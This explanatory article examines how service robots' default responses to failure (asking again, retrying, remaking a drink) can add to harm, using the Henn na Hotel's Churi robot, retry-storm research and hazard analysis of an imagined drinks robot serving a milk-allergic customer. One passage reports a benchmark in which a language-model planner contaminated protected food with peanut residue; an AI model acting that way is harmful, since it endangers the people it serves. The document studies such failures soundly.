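# Fail-safe design for service robots: how repeated requests and remade products can add to harm

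## Service robots, their failures and their default responses

A service robot does useful work for people outside factories, such as carrying luggage, cleaning floors, answering questions at a reception desk or making drinks. It sometimes fails, so its designers have to decide beforehand how it will respond. They usually give it a default behaviour, which it follows when nothing more specific in its program or training applies. It may ask the customer to repeat the order, try the movement again, make the product again, stop, or call a member of staff. Such a default often repairs the failure but sometimes causes further harm.

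### The Henn na Hotel

The Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, opened in 2015, and Guinness recognised it as the world's first robot hotel. The Wall Street Journal's *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots* (2019) describes the night that one guest, Yoshihisa Ishikawa, spent there. Every few hours the doll-shaped assistant in his room woke him by saying, "Sorry, I couldn't catch that. Could you repeat your request?" By six in the morning he had worked out that his heavy snoring was triggering the robot, which he was not sure how to turn off.

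The assistant was called Churi. The electronics maker Sharp developed it with Huis Ten Bosch, the theme park's company. According to a notice from Japan's electronics industry association, JEITA (*コンシェルジュロボット「ちゅーりーロボ」及び「ポーターロボット」*), the plan was to put one by the bed in each of the hotel's 144 rooms. Churi could manage simple small talk and adjust the heating and lights on a spoken command. Because the hotel relied on it to take guests' requests, the rooms had no telephone. Another guest, Atsushi Nishiguchi, found this out in 2017 when he tried to ring reception after an angry exchange with the robot, and he had to call the hotel's main number from his own mobile. When it announced the hotel, Huis Ten Bosch (2015) listed service robots as a way to cut labour costs.

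Snoring was probably not the only sound that activated Churi by mistake. Gizmodo's *Robots Ruin Robot Hotel* (2019) quotes a guest who complained in a 2016 review that the robot spoke while people in the room were talking to each other, and could not help when they did need it. The robot seems to have treated their conversation as a request, just as it did with snoring.

By early 2019 the hotel had removed more than half of its 243 robots, including Churi. TacoTravels' *What’s Happening to Henn na Hotel?* (2019), a blog post relaying a report by the Japanese broadcaster FNN, gives the number left as 85. Kodama's *ロボットホテルの可能性と課題* (2020), a business-school study of robot hotels, adds that a newer talking robot replaced every Churi, and attributes the removals to complaints about robots responding to snores.

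That explanation puts too much weight on one fault. The hotel opened with about 80 robots and then added many more to entertain guests, and its general manager told The Wall Street Journal that problems began to mount at that point. Staff worked overtime to look after the machines. A visitor in 2016 thought that about half of the dancing robot dogs in the lobby were broken or out of charge. The two luggage carriers could reach only about two dozen of the hotel's more than 100 rooms. Most of the robots the hotel removed were entertainers, according to TacoTravels, who also mentions ageing technology and the work of charging everything. Churi had been in service for four years. Still, the robots that talked to guests did make work for staff. An employee who had worked there for three years said the job had become easier since guests stopped calling so often for help with the robots.

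### Separating the failure from the response

Two things went wrong in Ishikawa's room. Churi's software failed by treating snoring as speech, and the robot responded by asking him to repeat himself. If it had stayed silent, he would have slept on and never learned of the mistake.

Amplification is harm caused by the response to a failure, over and above what the failure alone would have caused. It can be put as a subtraction:

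amplification = (harm after the failure and the response) − (harm after the failure with no response)

For Ishikawa the second quantity is zero, so the amplification is the whole of his bad night.

The result can also be negative, which means that the default helped. Suppose a guest asks for the heating to be turned off, but a slamming door drowns out the words. If the robot stays silent, the guest remains too hot, whereas asking again takes a few seconds and lets the robot turn the heating off. Churi's sentence would have been appropriate here, but the software might have been unable to distinguish this situation from a snore, since in both cases it detected a sound but no usable request. One bad night is therefore not enough to determine whether asking again is a poor default. A designer needs to know how often each situation arises and how much harm a wrong response does in each, and both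 vary with the time of day. At three in the morning, a noise from the bed is much more likely to be a snore than a request, and speaking disturbs the guest much more than it would at noon.

Making Churi respond to fewer sounds would have helped the snorers, but the robot would also have missed more of other guests' requests, such as requests to switch off the lights. TacoTravels had heard of people who could not switch off their lights because the robot did not understand them. A rule that kept the robot quiet at night unless the guest said its name looks like a better remedy, as does an off switch that a sleepy person can find.

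Nobody observes the second quantity in the subtraction, the harm that would have occurred without the robot's response. It is easy to guess in the hotel case, but harder when a customer has sent back a wrong order and the robot has made it wrong again. Without the second attempt, the customer might have looked for an employee, left, or accepted the first order. Measuring amplification in such cases requires comparing people who encountered the response with similar people who did not.

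### Which robots count, and how many there are

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with some autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them, and a service robot as one that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment. Churi, a talking doll on a bedside table, may not strictly meet this definition, but the hotel, its guests and the press all called it a robot. The most relevant robots here are those that deal with customers.

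The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, follows the ISO wording with some refinements. Its *World Robotics 2025* (2025) defines a consumer robot as one that anybody can set up and use safely, such as a home vacuum cleaner, and a professional service robot as one that needs a trained operator. A robot in a café or hotel lobby does not fit neatly into either category, because someone on the staff has been trained to use it but the people around it have not. The federation expects transport robots that share a building with the public to anticipate unsafe behaviour by people nearby and to react safely, for example by slowing down or stopping.

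Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Transport and logistics robots made up 47% of these sales (117,500 robots), followed by hospitality robots and then professional cleaning robots. Suppliers also sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots.

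The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) puts sales of hospitality robots at more than 42,000 in 2024, down 11%. This category covers machines that prepare food and drink and machines that guide or inform visitors, and the second group makes up most of the total. Robots that carry plates to restaurant tables count as transport. Robots that meet customers therefore fall into at least two categories, and neither category's total shows how many there are.

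These figures all count robots sold in a single year, not robots in use. They come from a sample of suppliers (238 in the latest edition), and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. It also discourages comparing editions because the sample changes from year to year. The suppliers that reported for 2024 and 2025 sold nearly 450,000 professional robots in total, so at least several hundred thousand are probably in use, unless they wear out very quickly.

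Delivery robots are now common in hotels in China's big cities, according to New Atlas' *World's first hotel entirely staffed by robots to open in 2027* (2026). The manufacturer Pudu Robotics plans to open a hotel near Shenzhen in 2027 with robots in every role, from reception to food preparation. Henn na's owner had a similar ambition a decade earlier.

### A drinks robot and a customer with a milk allergy

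Some businesses already use robots to make drinks. A robot barista staffs a permanent coffee shop in a Shenzhen park. The Henn na Bar in Japan opened in November 2017 without a human bartender. Customers there order on a tablet and the robot mixes the drink, according to TacoTravels.

The running example is an imaginary service robot, an arm behind a café counter. It takes spoken orders, stores each one as an order record, picks up containers from fixed positions, pours, and sets the cup down in front of the customer. One employee looks after the robot and also clears the tables. A customer orders an oat milk latte and mentions that she has a milk allergy.

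A milk allergy is an immune reaction to the proteins in milk. It may cause a rash or vomiting, but it can also cause anaphylaxis, which affects breathing and blood pressure and can kill. In some people, a small amount of milk is enough to trigger anaphylaxis. An oat latte and a cow's-milk latte look much alike. Getting the wrong one would mildly annoy most customers, but it could put this customer in hospital.

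Suppose somebody has put a carton of cow's milk in the oat milk's place. This is a fault, a defect in the robot, its data or its supplies. It has no effect until somebody orders oat milk. A failure happens when the robot does not do what it is supposed to do, such as when it serves a cow's-milk latte to a customer who ordered oat. The milk in her cup is a hazard, a potential source of harm. The harm would be an allergic reaction, but she may notice the smell and leave the drink. Harm also includes lesser damage, such as a scald, a ruined coat or a lost night's sleep.

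Every robot has operating conditions, meaning the places, people, tasks and surroundings its makers designed, trained and tested it for. For the drinks robot, these might be a fairly quiet room, a menu of a dozen drinks and cartons of one shape. A school party shouting at the counter would fall outside these conditions, as would a new brand of oat milk in a taller carton. Churi's makers probably designed it for guests who were awake.

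A safe state is a condition in which the remaining risk is acceptable and which the robot can hold until help comes. For the café robot, that could mean the arm at rest, the valves shut and no drink within the customer's reach. An arm that freezes while holding a full cup of hot coffee over the customer's hand has not reached a safe state. Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure leads to a safe state. A simple example is a milk valve held open by electric power and closed by a spring, so that a power cut shuts off the milk.

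In a handoff, the robot transfers a situation to a person who has the information and authority to resolve it. The employee has to learn of the customer's allergy, her order and the container the robot used, and must be free to throw the drink away and open a fresh carton. A red light flashing above the counter provides neither the information nor the authority. Nishiguchi's call to the front desk in Sasebo was not a handoff either, because the guest had to arrange it himself, on his own telephone.

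### Five defaults and the reasons for choosing them

Asking the customer to repeat an order takes one sentence and a few seconds. It uses no ingredients and moves no heavy parts, and the customer is the one person who certainly knows what the order was. The designer also doesn't have to find out why the first attempt failed. If a coffee grinder drowned out the word "oat", for example, the robot only needs to ask again.

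A retry is a second attempt at the same action by the same method. For example, a gripper closes on a paper cup, the cup slips, and the gripper opens and closes again. The arm is already in position and the program for the movement exists, so a retry takes almost no extra work to build. A small change in how the cup sits is often enough for the next grip to hold.

A remake is a retry that produces a new product to replace a faulty one. It uses more ingredients and delays the queue by perhaps two minutes. A designer would choose it because a good human barista does the same when a customer brings a drink back, and because the customer can leave satisfied without an employee having to leave the tables. The new drink is safer than the old one only if the cause of the first failure is gone.

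Stopping suits machines whose main danger is their movement, because a stationary arm doesn't hit anyone. The rule is also easy to program, test and explain to a safety inspector. But once the robot stops, people in the queue get nothing until somebody restarts it.

Calling a person brings in someone who can do what the program cannot, such as read the label on the carton, smell the milk or ask the customer how severe her allergy is. It is the natural choice when the stakes are high or the cause is unknown. Owners tend to dislike it because they bought the robot to save staff time. It also works only if somebody is free to come, a worry Kodama raises about the Henn na chain, where each hotel had about ten staff to handle everything the robots could not.

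A designer can also chain these defaults, so that the drinks robot asks twice and then calls the employee. Asking again and trying again take little effort and often work, so they naturally come first in such a chain. Designers need to set the limit on these repeats as carefully as they choose the defaults. If Churi's software counted each bout of snoring as a new request, a rule of two questions per request would have let it keep asking until morning.

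## When a second attempt helps: the probability argument

How many repeats a designer should allow depends on why attempts fail. A transient cause, such as a coffee grinder drowning out one word of an order, is likely to be gone by the next attempt, so trying again can work. A persistent cause, such as a carton of cow's milk in the oat milk's place, is still there and will make the next attempt fail too. After one failure, the robot often can't tell which kind of cause it has met. Each failed retry is evidence of a persistent cause, because trying again would probably have worked if the cause had been transient.

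Designers of fault-tolerant computers faced this problem decades ago. In *Optimal Design and Use of Retry in Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems*, Lee and Shin worked out how long a computer should keep retrying to finish its task as early as possible. Lin and Shin write in *A Bayesian Approach to Fault Classification* that a computer cannot identify the type of a fault when it first detects it, so it commonly retries the failed instruction one or more times and then changes method, for example by restarting. They add that this works well because most faults in computers are not permanent. A café robot's designer cannot assume this about the faults that cause misheard orders and misplaced cartons.

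### What each failed retry reveals

Let p be the chance, after a first failure, that the cause is persistent. Let f be the chance that a retry fails when the cause is transient. A retry always fails when the cause is persistent. After k failed retries, all the persistent cases remain, along with a fraction f^k of the transient ones. The chance that the cause is persistent is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f^k)

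This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The next retry works only if the cause is transient and the retry does not fail by bad luck. Its chance of success is therefore the chance that the cause is transient multiplied by 1 − f, where f is the chance that a retry fails by bad luck when the cause is transient.

Of 1,000 orders that have each failed once, 300 have a persistent cause if p = 0.3, and the other 700 have a transient one. If f = 0.2, the first retry fixes 560 of those 700. That leaves 440 orders, including the 300 that retrying cannot fix.

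| Failed retries so far | Orders still unresolved | Chance that the cause is persistent | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30% | 56% |
| 1 | 440 | 68% | 25% |
| 2 | 328 | 91% | 7% |
| 3 | 306 | 98% | 1% |

The values of p and f are illustrative. Researchers have measured how often people's repeated requests succeed in speech systems, but a designer would need separate figures for gripping cups or pouring milk.

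The value of p also depends on the failure. If the microphone picked up a grinder at full volume, p might be 0.05, and asking again would work about three times in four. If a customer hands back a latte and says it tastes of cow's milk, p might be 0.9, and a remake would work only 8% of the time. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supplies customers with software that retries only "plausibly transient" errors, such as a dropped connection. That software can sort errors by type, whereas the café robot has to infer the cause from a noise level or a complaint.

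The formula also assumes that every retry has the same chance of failing from a transient cause, regardless of earlier failures. If the robot asks again half a second later, the grinder is probably still running, so a second failure is weak evidence of a persistent cause. Waiting for the grinder to stop lowers f and makes another failure stronger evidence.

Lin and Shin also deal with intermittent faults, which come and go, such as those caused by a loose connection. A retry may work, but the fault may return an hour later. A café robot whose valve sometimes sticks could succeed on every retry and still keep spoiling drinks all week.

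### When to stop retrying and call a person

A low chance of success can still justify a retry if failure does little harm. Suppose an employee can always fix the problem, but calling one does harm c through the interruption and the customer's wait. Each failed retry does harm h, a successful one does none, and the next retry has a chance s of working.

Calling the employee now costs c. The alternative is to retry once and call the employee only if that fails. This costs nothing with chance s, and h + c with chance 1 − s, so its expected cost is (1 − s)(h + c). The retry is worthwhile when

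(1 − s)(h + c) < c

Dividing both sides by h + c and rearranging gives

s > h / (c + h)

With c = 1 and h = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. The first two retries, at 56% and 25%, are above it, and the third, at 7%, is below. The expected total cost is 1 for calling the employee at once, 0.53 for allowing one retry, 0.48 for two and 0.52 for three, so allowing two is best. A designer doesn't need to consider later retries, because in this model s only falls as retries fail.

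If the customer has a milk allergy and h = 4, the threshold becomes 4/5, or 80%, and even the first retry falls short of it. Allowing that retry would raise the expected cost from 1 to 2.2. These costs are illustrative too, and 4 is a low figure for a reaction that can kill. If a failed remake were 99 times as bad as interrupting an employee, the robot would need to be more than 99% sure of getting the drink right.

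The threshold falls as c rises, which can mislead a designer. Suppose the only employee is busy and c rises to 16. With h still at 4, the threshold drops to 20%, and the formula appears to justify two remakes for the allergic customer. But the robot could instead refund her and withhold the drink, which might have a cost of 2 on the same scale. The threshold would then be 67%, and the robot should not attempt a remake. So c should be the cost of the lowest-cost safe alternative, whether or not it involves a person.

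### Actions that a robot can safely repeat

The size of h depends largely on the action. Engineers call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Pressing a lift button that is already lit is idempotent. So is a command that sends a robot's arm to a fixed position, since an arm already there does not move. A command to move the arm ten centimetres forward is not idempotent, because repeating it moves the arm another ten centimetres.

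Idempotence matters most when nobody knows whether the first attempt worked. Programs usually set a timeout, which limits how long they wait for a reply. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide for software engineers from the Amazon Builders' Library, warns that an action may have taken effect even if the reply never arrived. If a café robot charges a card and the connection drops, the bank may already have taken the money, and a second charge would make the customer pay twice. The usual remedy is to attach a unique number to the request so that the receiving computer can recognise a duplicate.

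The same trick works less well for physical products. The engineer Marc Brooker describes a pizzeria (Marc's Blog, 2014) whose workers sometimes leave in the middle of an order. The owner then gives the order to somebody else, so two pizzas may reach the same house. Each order has its own number, and if the customer has already received a pizza with that number, the driver takes the duplicate away. The customer ends up with one pizza, but the workers have still baked two.

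Robot actions differ in the same way:

| Action | What a repeat adds | Idempotent? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a menu | A few seconds' delay | Yes |
| Charging a card | A second payment | Only if the payment system recognises duplicates |
| Dispensing a drink | An overflowing cup or a second drink | No |
| Pushing an arm against an obstacle | More pressure, and possibly more damage | No |

A sensor that detects a full cup can prevent a second pour but cannot undo the first. Pushing a jammed drawer again might free it, or it might crush a hand that the first push had only bruised.

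Asking a question is harder to classify. It doesn't change the order record, so a programmer might treat it as idempotent, but every repeat wakes a sleeping guest again. An idempotent action can also do harm the first time, as when an arm moves to a position where somebody is resting a hand.

### When one response triggers the next

Unlike the harmful failed retries discussed so far, the robot's response in an escalation loop makes the next failure, or the next trigger for the same response, more likely. For example, a bedside robot hears a snore and asks the guest to repeat his request. The question half wakes him, he turns over and mutters, and the robot treats the muttering as another request.

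Let g be the average number of further responses that each response triggers. The first response leads to g more on average, those lead to g², and so on. For g below 1, the expected total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

With g = 0.5, the robot speaks twice on average for each snore that sets it off. With g = 0.8 it speaks five times, and with g = 0.9 ten times, so a small change in g has a large effect near 1. When g is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit. In a real bedroom, something outside the formula would end the exchange, probably the guest unplugging the robot.

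A robot can disturb a guest repeatedly without being in a loop. Churi woke Yoshihisa Ishikawa every few hours, which fits a robot reacting to new snores better than one reacting to noises caused by its own speech. If n outside noises trigger the robot during the night, the expected total number of triggers is n/(1 − g). A less sensitive microphone lowers n. To lower g, a designer might make the robot ignore all sound for ten seconds after it speaks, but a guest who wanted something would probably answer during those ten seconds. Having the robot respond only to its name would lower both n and g.

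In a café, remaking drinks could lengthen the queue, and the noise of a longer queue could cause more misheard orders and so more remakes. The same rule might be harmless on a quiet morning, with g at 0.1, but bring the loop close to runaway at lunchtime.

### Retry storms in computing

Amazon's Builders' Library guide calls retries "selfish", because a program that retries a request takes up more of a server's time to improve its own chance of success. This does little harm while failures are rare, but if requests are failing because the server is overloaded, retries add to the overload.

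Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on keeping online services running, describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second but receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the programs that sent them try again a second later. The server now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200. A second later it rejects 300, and eventually it may crash, shifting its load to other servers and overloading them too. Even if new requests fall to 9,000 per second, the server may not recover, because rejecting requests also takes work.

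Retries multiply when several layers of a system each make their own. In Google's example, three layers of software each make up to four attempts, so one click by a user can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on a database. Amazon's example has five layers with three tries each, which makes 243 attempts. A robot can have layers too. If the gripper tries three times to pick up a cup, the drink-making program runs the whole recipe up to three times, and the ordering program allows three versions of the drink, the gripper may close on cups 27 times for one customer. An engineer who sets one of these limits may not know about the other two.

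In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave the name "metastable failure" to an overload that a feedback loop sustains after the temporary problem that triggered it has gone. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found mostly by searching public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. Metastable failures also caused at least 4 of 15 major outages at AWS in a decade, and one incident at IBM lasted more than three days. Companies tend to publish reports on their worst outages, so the sample shows how severe retry storms can be but not how common they are. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastable failures as rare but responsible for a surprising number of widely reported cloud outages.

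Huang and colleagues also proved that a system cannot get stuck in this way if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest amplification the feedback loop can produce. Here "amplification" means extra work or lost capacity, not harm. If a program may retry at most twice, each request causes at most three attempts, so a system that loses no capacity is safe below a third of full load. If retries are unlimited, no load meets the condition. A robot that takes two minutes to make each drink can make 30 an hour. With up to two remakes per order, the condition guarantees recovery from a bad spell only below 10 orders an hour, though a busier café may still recover.

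A limit on retries is therefore not enough for a busy system, as Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. They simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. A second program resent a request whenever four steps passed without an answer. The system recovered after a small surge in demand. After a larger one, the backlog kept growing even when demand had returned to normal, because the server was spending its time on repeats of requests it had already handled. The problem came from combining two programs that each worked sensibly alone.

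### Retry budgets, growing delays and circuit breakers

A retry budget limits retries across a whole system, not just for one request. Google suggests, for example, allowing a program 60 retries a minute and not retrying failed requests beyond that limit. Amazon's engineers use a "token bucket", in which each retry uses up a token. Once the tokens run out, the program can retry only at a fixed slow rate. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, a retry quota is now part of the standard setting in its software.

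A café robot could be limited to three remakes an hour, after which it would have to call the employee. This would help when one fault affects many orders, which a limit per order cannot address. If cow's milk is standing in the oat milk's place, every oat latte will be wrong, and a limit of two remakes per order starts again with each customer. Lin and Shin's method uses evidence from earlier faults. When the same symptom returns soon after a successful retry, the computer may classify both occurrences as signs of one intermittent fault. Likewise, once two customers have sent back oat lattes, the robot should use a much higher p for the third.

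With exponential backoff, a program waits longer after each failure, perhaps one second, then two, then four. Both companies also recommend adding a random amount to each delay, since programs that failed together would otherwise all retry together. In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, exponential backoff prevented the runaway backlog. Serving new requests before retries also prevented it, without the extra waiting. A café could copt that approach by making new orders before remakes, though the customer with the wrong drink would then wait longest. Delays help only if the cause of the failure goes away in the meantime, so waiting can help when the cause is a running grinder but not when it is the wrong carton.

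A circuit breaker stops all requests to part of a system once errors pass a set level. Amazon's engineers prefer the token bucket, because a circuit breaker gives a system a second mode that is hard to test and can slow recovery. A circuit breaker may still suit a drinks robot better. If the robot stops selling oat drinks after one customer reports cow's milk, and starts again only when the employee has checked the carton, it loses a few sales while it waits. With a token bucket, it would keep serving the wrong milk at a slower rate.

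Designers can also predict some of these problems before a system opens to the public. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combine mathematical queue models with simulations to find the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable. Retries are still difficult to get right. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, attribute two thirds of the retry bugs they studied to bad policies and one third to broken mechanisms. Such bugs are hard to catch in testing because testers have to simulate errors that come and go.

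### Why a served drink is different

Lin and Shin write that after a successful retry, a computer carries on "as if nothing had happened". Software can often return to an earlier state and start again. A program cannot recall an email, but a bank can at least refund a duplicate payment. A café robot cannot take back a drink that somebody has swallowed. If the allergic customer takes a sip of the first latte and the second is made with oat milk, the remake counts in the retry model as a success with no harm done, even though she may still need an ambulance.

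Computers also tend to detect faults sooner. Lin and Shin assume that a computer detects each fault as soon as it occurs. They warn that retrying an instruction doesn't work if detection is delayed, because the computer cannot tell which instruction to repeat. The café robot may detect only that the cup is full and in the right place and record the order as complete, leaving the customer to discover the failure by tasting the drink.

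Runaway overload is probably a smaller danger in a café than in a data centre. A café robot has one queue, and people who see a long queue go elsewhere, which reduces the load. Programs keep sending requests unless someone has written a rule to stop them.

A designer can make the robot's situation more like the computer's by moving the checks earlier. Reading the barcode on a carton is idempotent, so the robot can try it ten times before it pours, adding a few seconds. Once the customer is holding a cup with the milk in it, a mistake about the carton is much harder to put right.

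## Hazard analysis of a drinks robot that remakes an order

To decide where to put checks, a designer has to work out what could go wrong with a drink and which problems a remake would not fix. Engineers do this through hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, preferably done before the robot serves anyone. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from single steps that can fail, while system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands, which can be dangerous even when every part works.

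### Listing failures and ranking them

The car industry has long used FMEA. *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025) describes it as bottom-up, because the analyst begins with individual failures and works up to their effects. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a study of its use in healthcare, lists the steps in a table. A team from several disciplines picks a high-risk process, draws it as a flowchart, looks for failures in it and their causes and effects, and scores each failure.

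For the café robot, one function on the list would be "pour oat milk". Its failure modes, or ways of going wrong, include pouring nothing, pouring too much and pouring cow's milk. For each one, the team records the effect on the customer, the possible causes and any existing controls that would prevent or reveal it. If the robot pours cow's milk, the effect on an allergic customer could be anaphylaxis. The cause might be a carton in the wrong place, and the only control might be a sticker on the shelf.

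The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000, and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

Suppose the team scores the cow's milk failure 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 6 for detection, and scores a cup slipping from the gripper 3, 8 and 5. Both multiply to 120, so a possible death and a spilled coffee get the same priority. If the team then raises the severity of the spill from 3 to 4, its number rises to 160 and it ranks above the cow's milk failure.

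The scores are ordinal, so they show only rank. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed" for this reason, and also because very different failures can get the same number and the scale has gaps. For example, no three scores multiply to a number between 900 and 1,000.

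According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a newer handbook from the car-industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaces the multiplication with a lookup table that combines the three ratings, so that low scores on the other two can't cancel out a high severity. A café owner could follow an even simpler rule and control any failure that could kill somebody, however rare it seems. Listing the failures is still worthwhile, whether or not the team scores them.

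### Putting the remake on the worksheet

A remake needs its own line on the hazard worksheet, with its own failure modes, because it is an action the robot takes. An ordinary worksheet would probably list it only as an existing control, with the robot making another drink if the customer gets the wrong milk. In *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that, for mobile robots on construction sites, a measure against one danger can create another or make it more likely. They repeat the risk assessment after every fix.

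The remake's function is to replace a faulty drink with a correct one that is safe for the customer. It can fail in at least five ways:

| Situation | Effect of the remake | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The order record lists a latte, not an oat latte | The same wrong drink | Asking the customer to confirm the order |
| The oat milk container holds cow's milk | Cow's milk again | Identifying the contents |
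| Cow's milk is left on the steam wand | Oat milk with traces of cow's milk | A record of what the wand has touched |
| The first cup is still in place | Hot coffee overflowing, or two similar cups on the counter | A sensor under the cup |
| The customer has already drunk some | A correct drink for somebody who may be falling ill | Asking the customer |

The steam wand, a metal pipe that heats and froths the milk, is the least obvious of these. A one-off mistake can turn it into a persistent cause of failure. Suppose the arm picks up cow's milk by mistake, then takes the right carton for the remake. The first drink has left cow's milk on the wand, so the remake may contain traces of it unless somebody cleans the wand first.

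A robot can only deal with this if it keeps track of what has touched what. In *HygieneRoboBench*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested planning software on 624 simulated household tasks, giving it a history of earlier contacts and cleaning. They point out that a record of washing an object does not show that the object is clean if something dirty may have touched it since. In one task, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash put the leftovers away as asked, but used a gripper that had picked up peanut residue from a shared handle, contaminating a container of food it was supposed to protect.

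The five language models that Chen and colleagues tested handled between 47% and 91% of the tasks safely, counting correct refusals of the few tasks that had no safe solution. A planner that replayed the whole contact history before choosing its actions managed 94%. None of its plans broke a hygiene rule. Its failures were all wrong refusals or missing answers, which are safer for an allergic customer than a contaminated drink. However, the benchmark gave every planner explicit rules about how contamination spreads, and nobody in a café knows exactly how much milk a burst of steam leaves on a wand.

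The last hazard in the table is the most serious, because the customer may spend two minutes waiting for a perfect remake when she needs adrenaline.

### When a remake command is unsafe

In several of these situations, the arm, the valves and the software all work as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA to find dangers of this kind. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides STPA into four steps.

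The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. A loss can involve anything stakeholders value, from a life to a customer's goodwill. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, a narrower definition than "a potential source of harm". For the café, one hazard is that a drink containing milk is within reach of a customer with a milk allergy.

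Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The ordering program commands the arm, and sensors send back the cup's weight. The employee can stop the robot, and the customer can press a button to complain.

The third step is to find unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: because the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas use the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, which are necessary after landing but dangerous during take-off. The command is the same, so the analyst has to write down the context that makes it unsafe. For the remake command, the results might look like this:

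| How the command is unsafe | Context |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The robot has dropped a correct drink, and the customer gets nothing |
| Given | The order record is wrong, the oat container holds cow's milk, or the customer feels ill |
| Mistimed | Nobody has yet cleaned the wand or removed the first cup |
| Kept up too long | Remakes remain available to later customers after one has reported cow's milk |

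A single remake command has no duration, so the last row covers the permission to remake, which stays on until someone or something turns it off. Cleaning the wand takes time, and stopping too soon leaves residue. The table also shows that an allergic customer loses only a drink or a few minutes if the robot withholds the remake.

The fourth step is to find out why the controller might give an unsafe command. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists missing feedback and an incorrect process model among the causes. A process model is the information a controller holds about what it controls. The café robot's process model is the order record and a list of where each container stands, and both can be wrong even when every sensor works.

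The complaint button is an example of poor feedback. If the only button is "make it again", the robot receives the same signal whether a customer's coffee is lukewarm or their lips are swelling. An FMEA of the robot's parts might miss this problem because the button works as designed.

Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts not to cross out an unsafe command because a safeguard exists. The customer might smell the milk before drinking, but a designer should still prevent the robot from serving it. This makes STPA a worst-case method, and it does not estimate how often a remake would go wrong. The quality of its results also depends on the control structure diagram it starts from. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that STPA cannot guarantee a complete model. An analyst who left the steam wand out of the diagram could go through all four steps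 without finding the residue.

### Ten wrong drinks in a thousand

An invented example shows how much the cause of a failure matters. Of 1,000 drinks ordered by customers with a milk allergy, 10 contain cow's milk. Six of these failures are persistent, four because the order record is wrong and two because a container holds the wrong milk. The other four are one-off slips in which the arm picks up the neighbouring carton. All ten customers notice the smell and hand the drink back without tasting it.

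If the robot remakes all ten drinks from the same records and containers, it corrects the four slips at most and repeats the other six mistakes. It corrects fewer than four if cow's milk is left on the wand. A remake therefore works at most 40% of the time, well below the 80% threshold calculated earlier for an allergic customer.

None of these ten customers would have drunk any milk without the remake, but six of them now receive a second dangerous drink. They may also be less careful with this one, since they have just complained about the milk and the robot appears to have dealt with it. The possible amplification is six allergic reactions.

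The designer might try to prevent this by having the software compare the robot's log of what it did with the order record before the robot hands over the cup. In the four cases with a wrong record, both the record and the log show an ordinary latte. In the two cases with a wrong container, the record lists oat milk and the log shows that the arm used the container in the oat milk's position. The log therefore matches the record in all six cases, and the drinks pass the check. The check might catch the four slips, but a remake would probably have corrected those anyway.

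Making the check more accurate barely helps. If it misses one slip in ten, an average of 6.4 of the ten wrong drinks get past it, and reducing the misses to one in a hundred only lowers that average to 6.04. Running the check again on a separate computer would not catch the six either, because both computers would be reading the same wrong information.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes two or more parts of a system fail together, such as a process and the check on it. A check is independent of a fault if the fault cannot affect how the check gets its information. A check can be independent of one fault but not another, so no single check on the list below covers every fault.

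| Check | 4 wrong records | 2 wrong containers | 4 one-off slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the robot's log with the order record | 0 caught | 0 caught | Up to 4 caught |
| Scan the carton before pouring and compare it with the order record | 0 caught | Up to 2 caught | Up to 4 caught |
| Ask the customer to confirm the order and the allergy | Up to 4 caught | 0 caught | 0 caught |

The robot needs both the scan and the customer's confirmation to have a chance of catching all ten. Even then, the scan won't detect cow's milk that an employee has poured into an oat milk carton, because it identifies the carton and not the liquid.

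The numbers are made up, but errors like these happen in ordinary kitchens. *Top 5 allergen mistakes small food businesses make*, published by CIEH, a professional body for environmental health, describes allergy requests that never reach the kitchen and dishes that go to the wrong customer. It also warns that suppliers can change an ingredient without making this obvious. A robot that recognises the barcode could then accept a product whose recipe has changed.

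### Official advice on allergen mistakes

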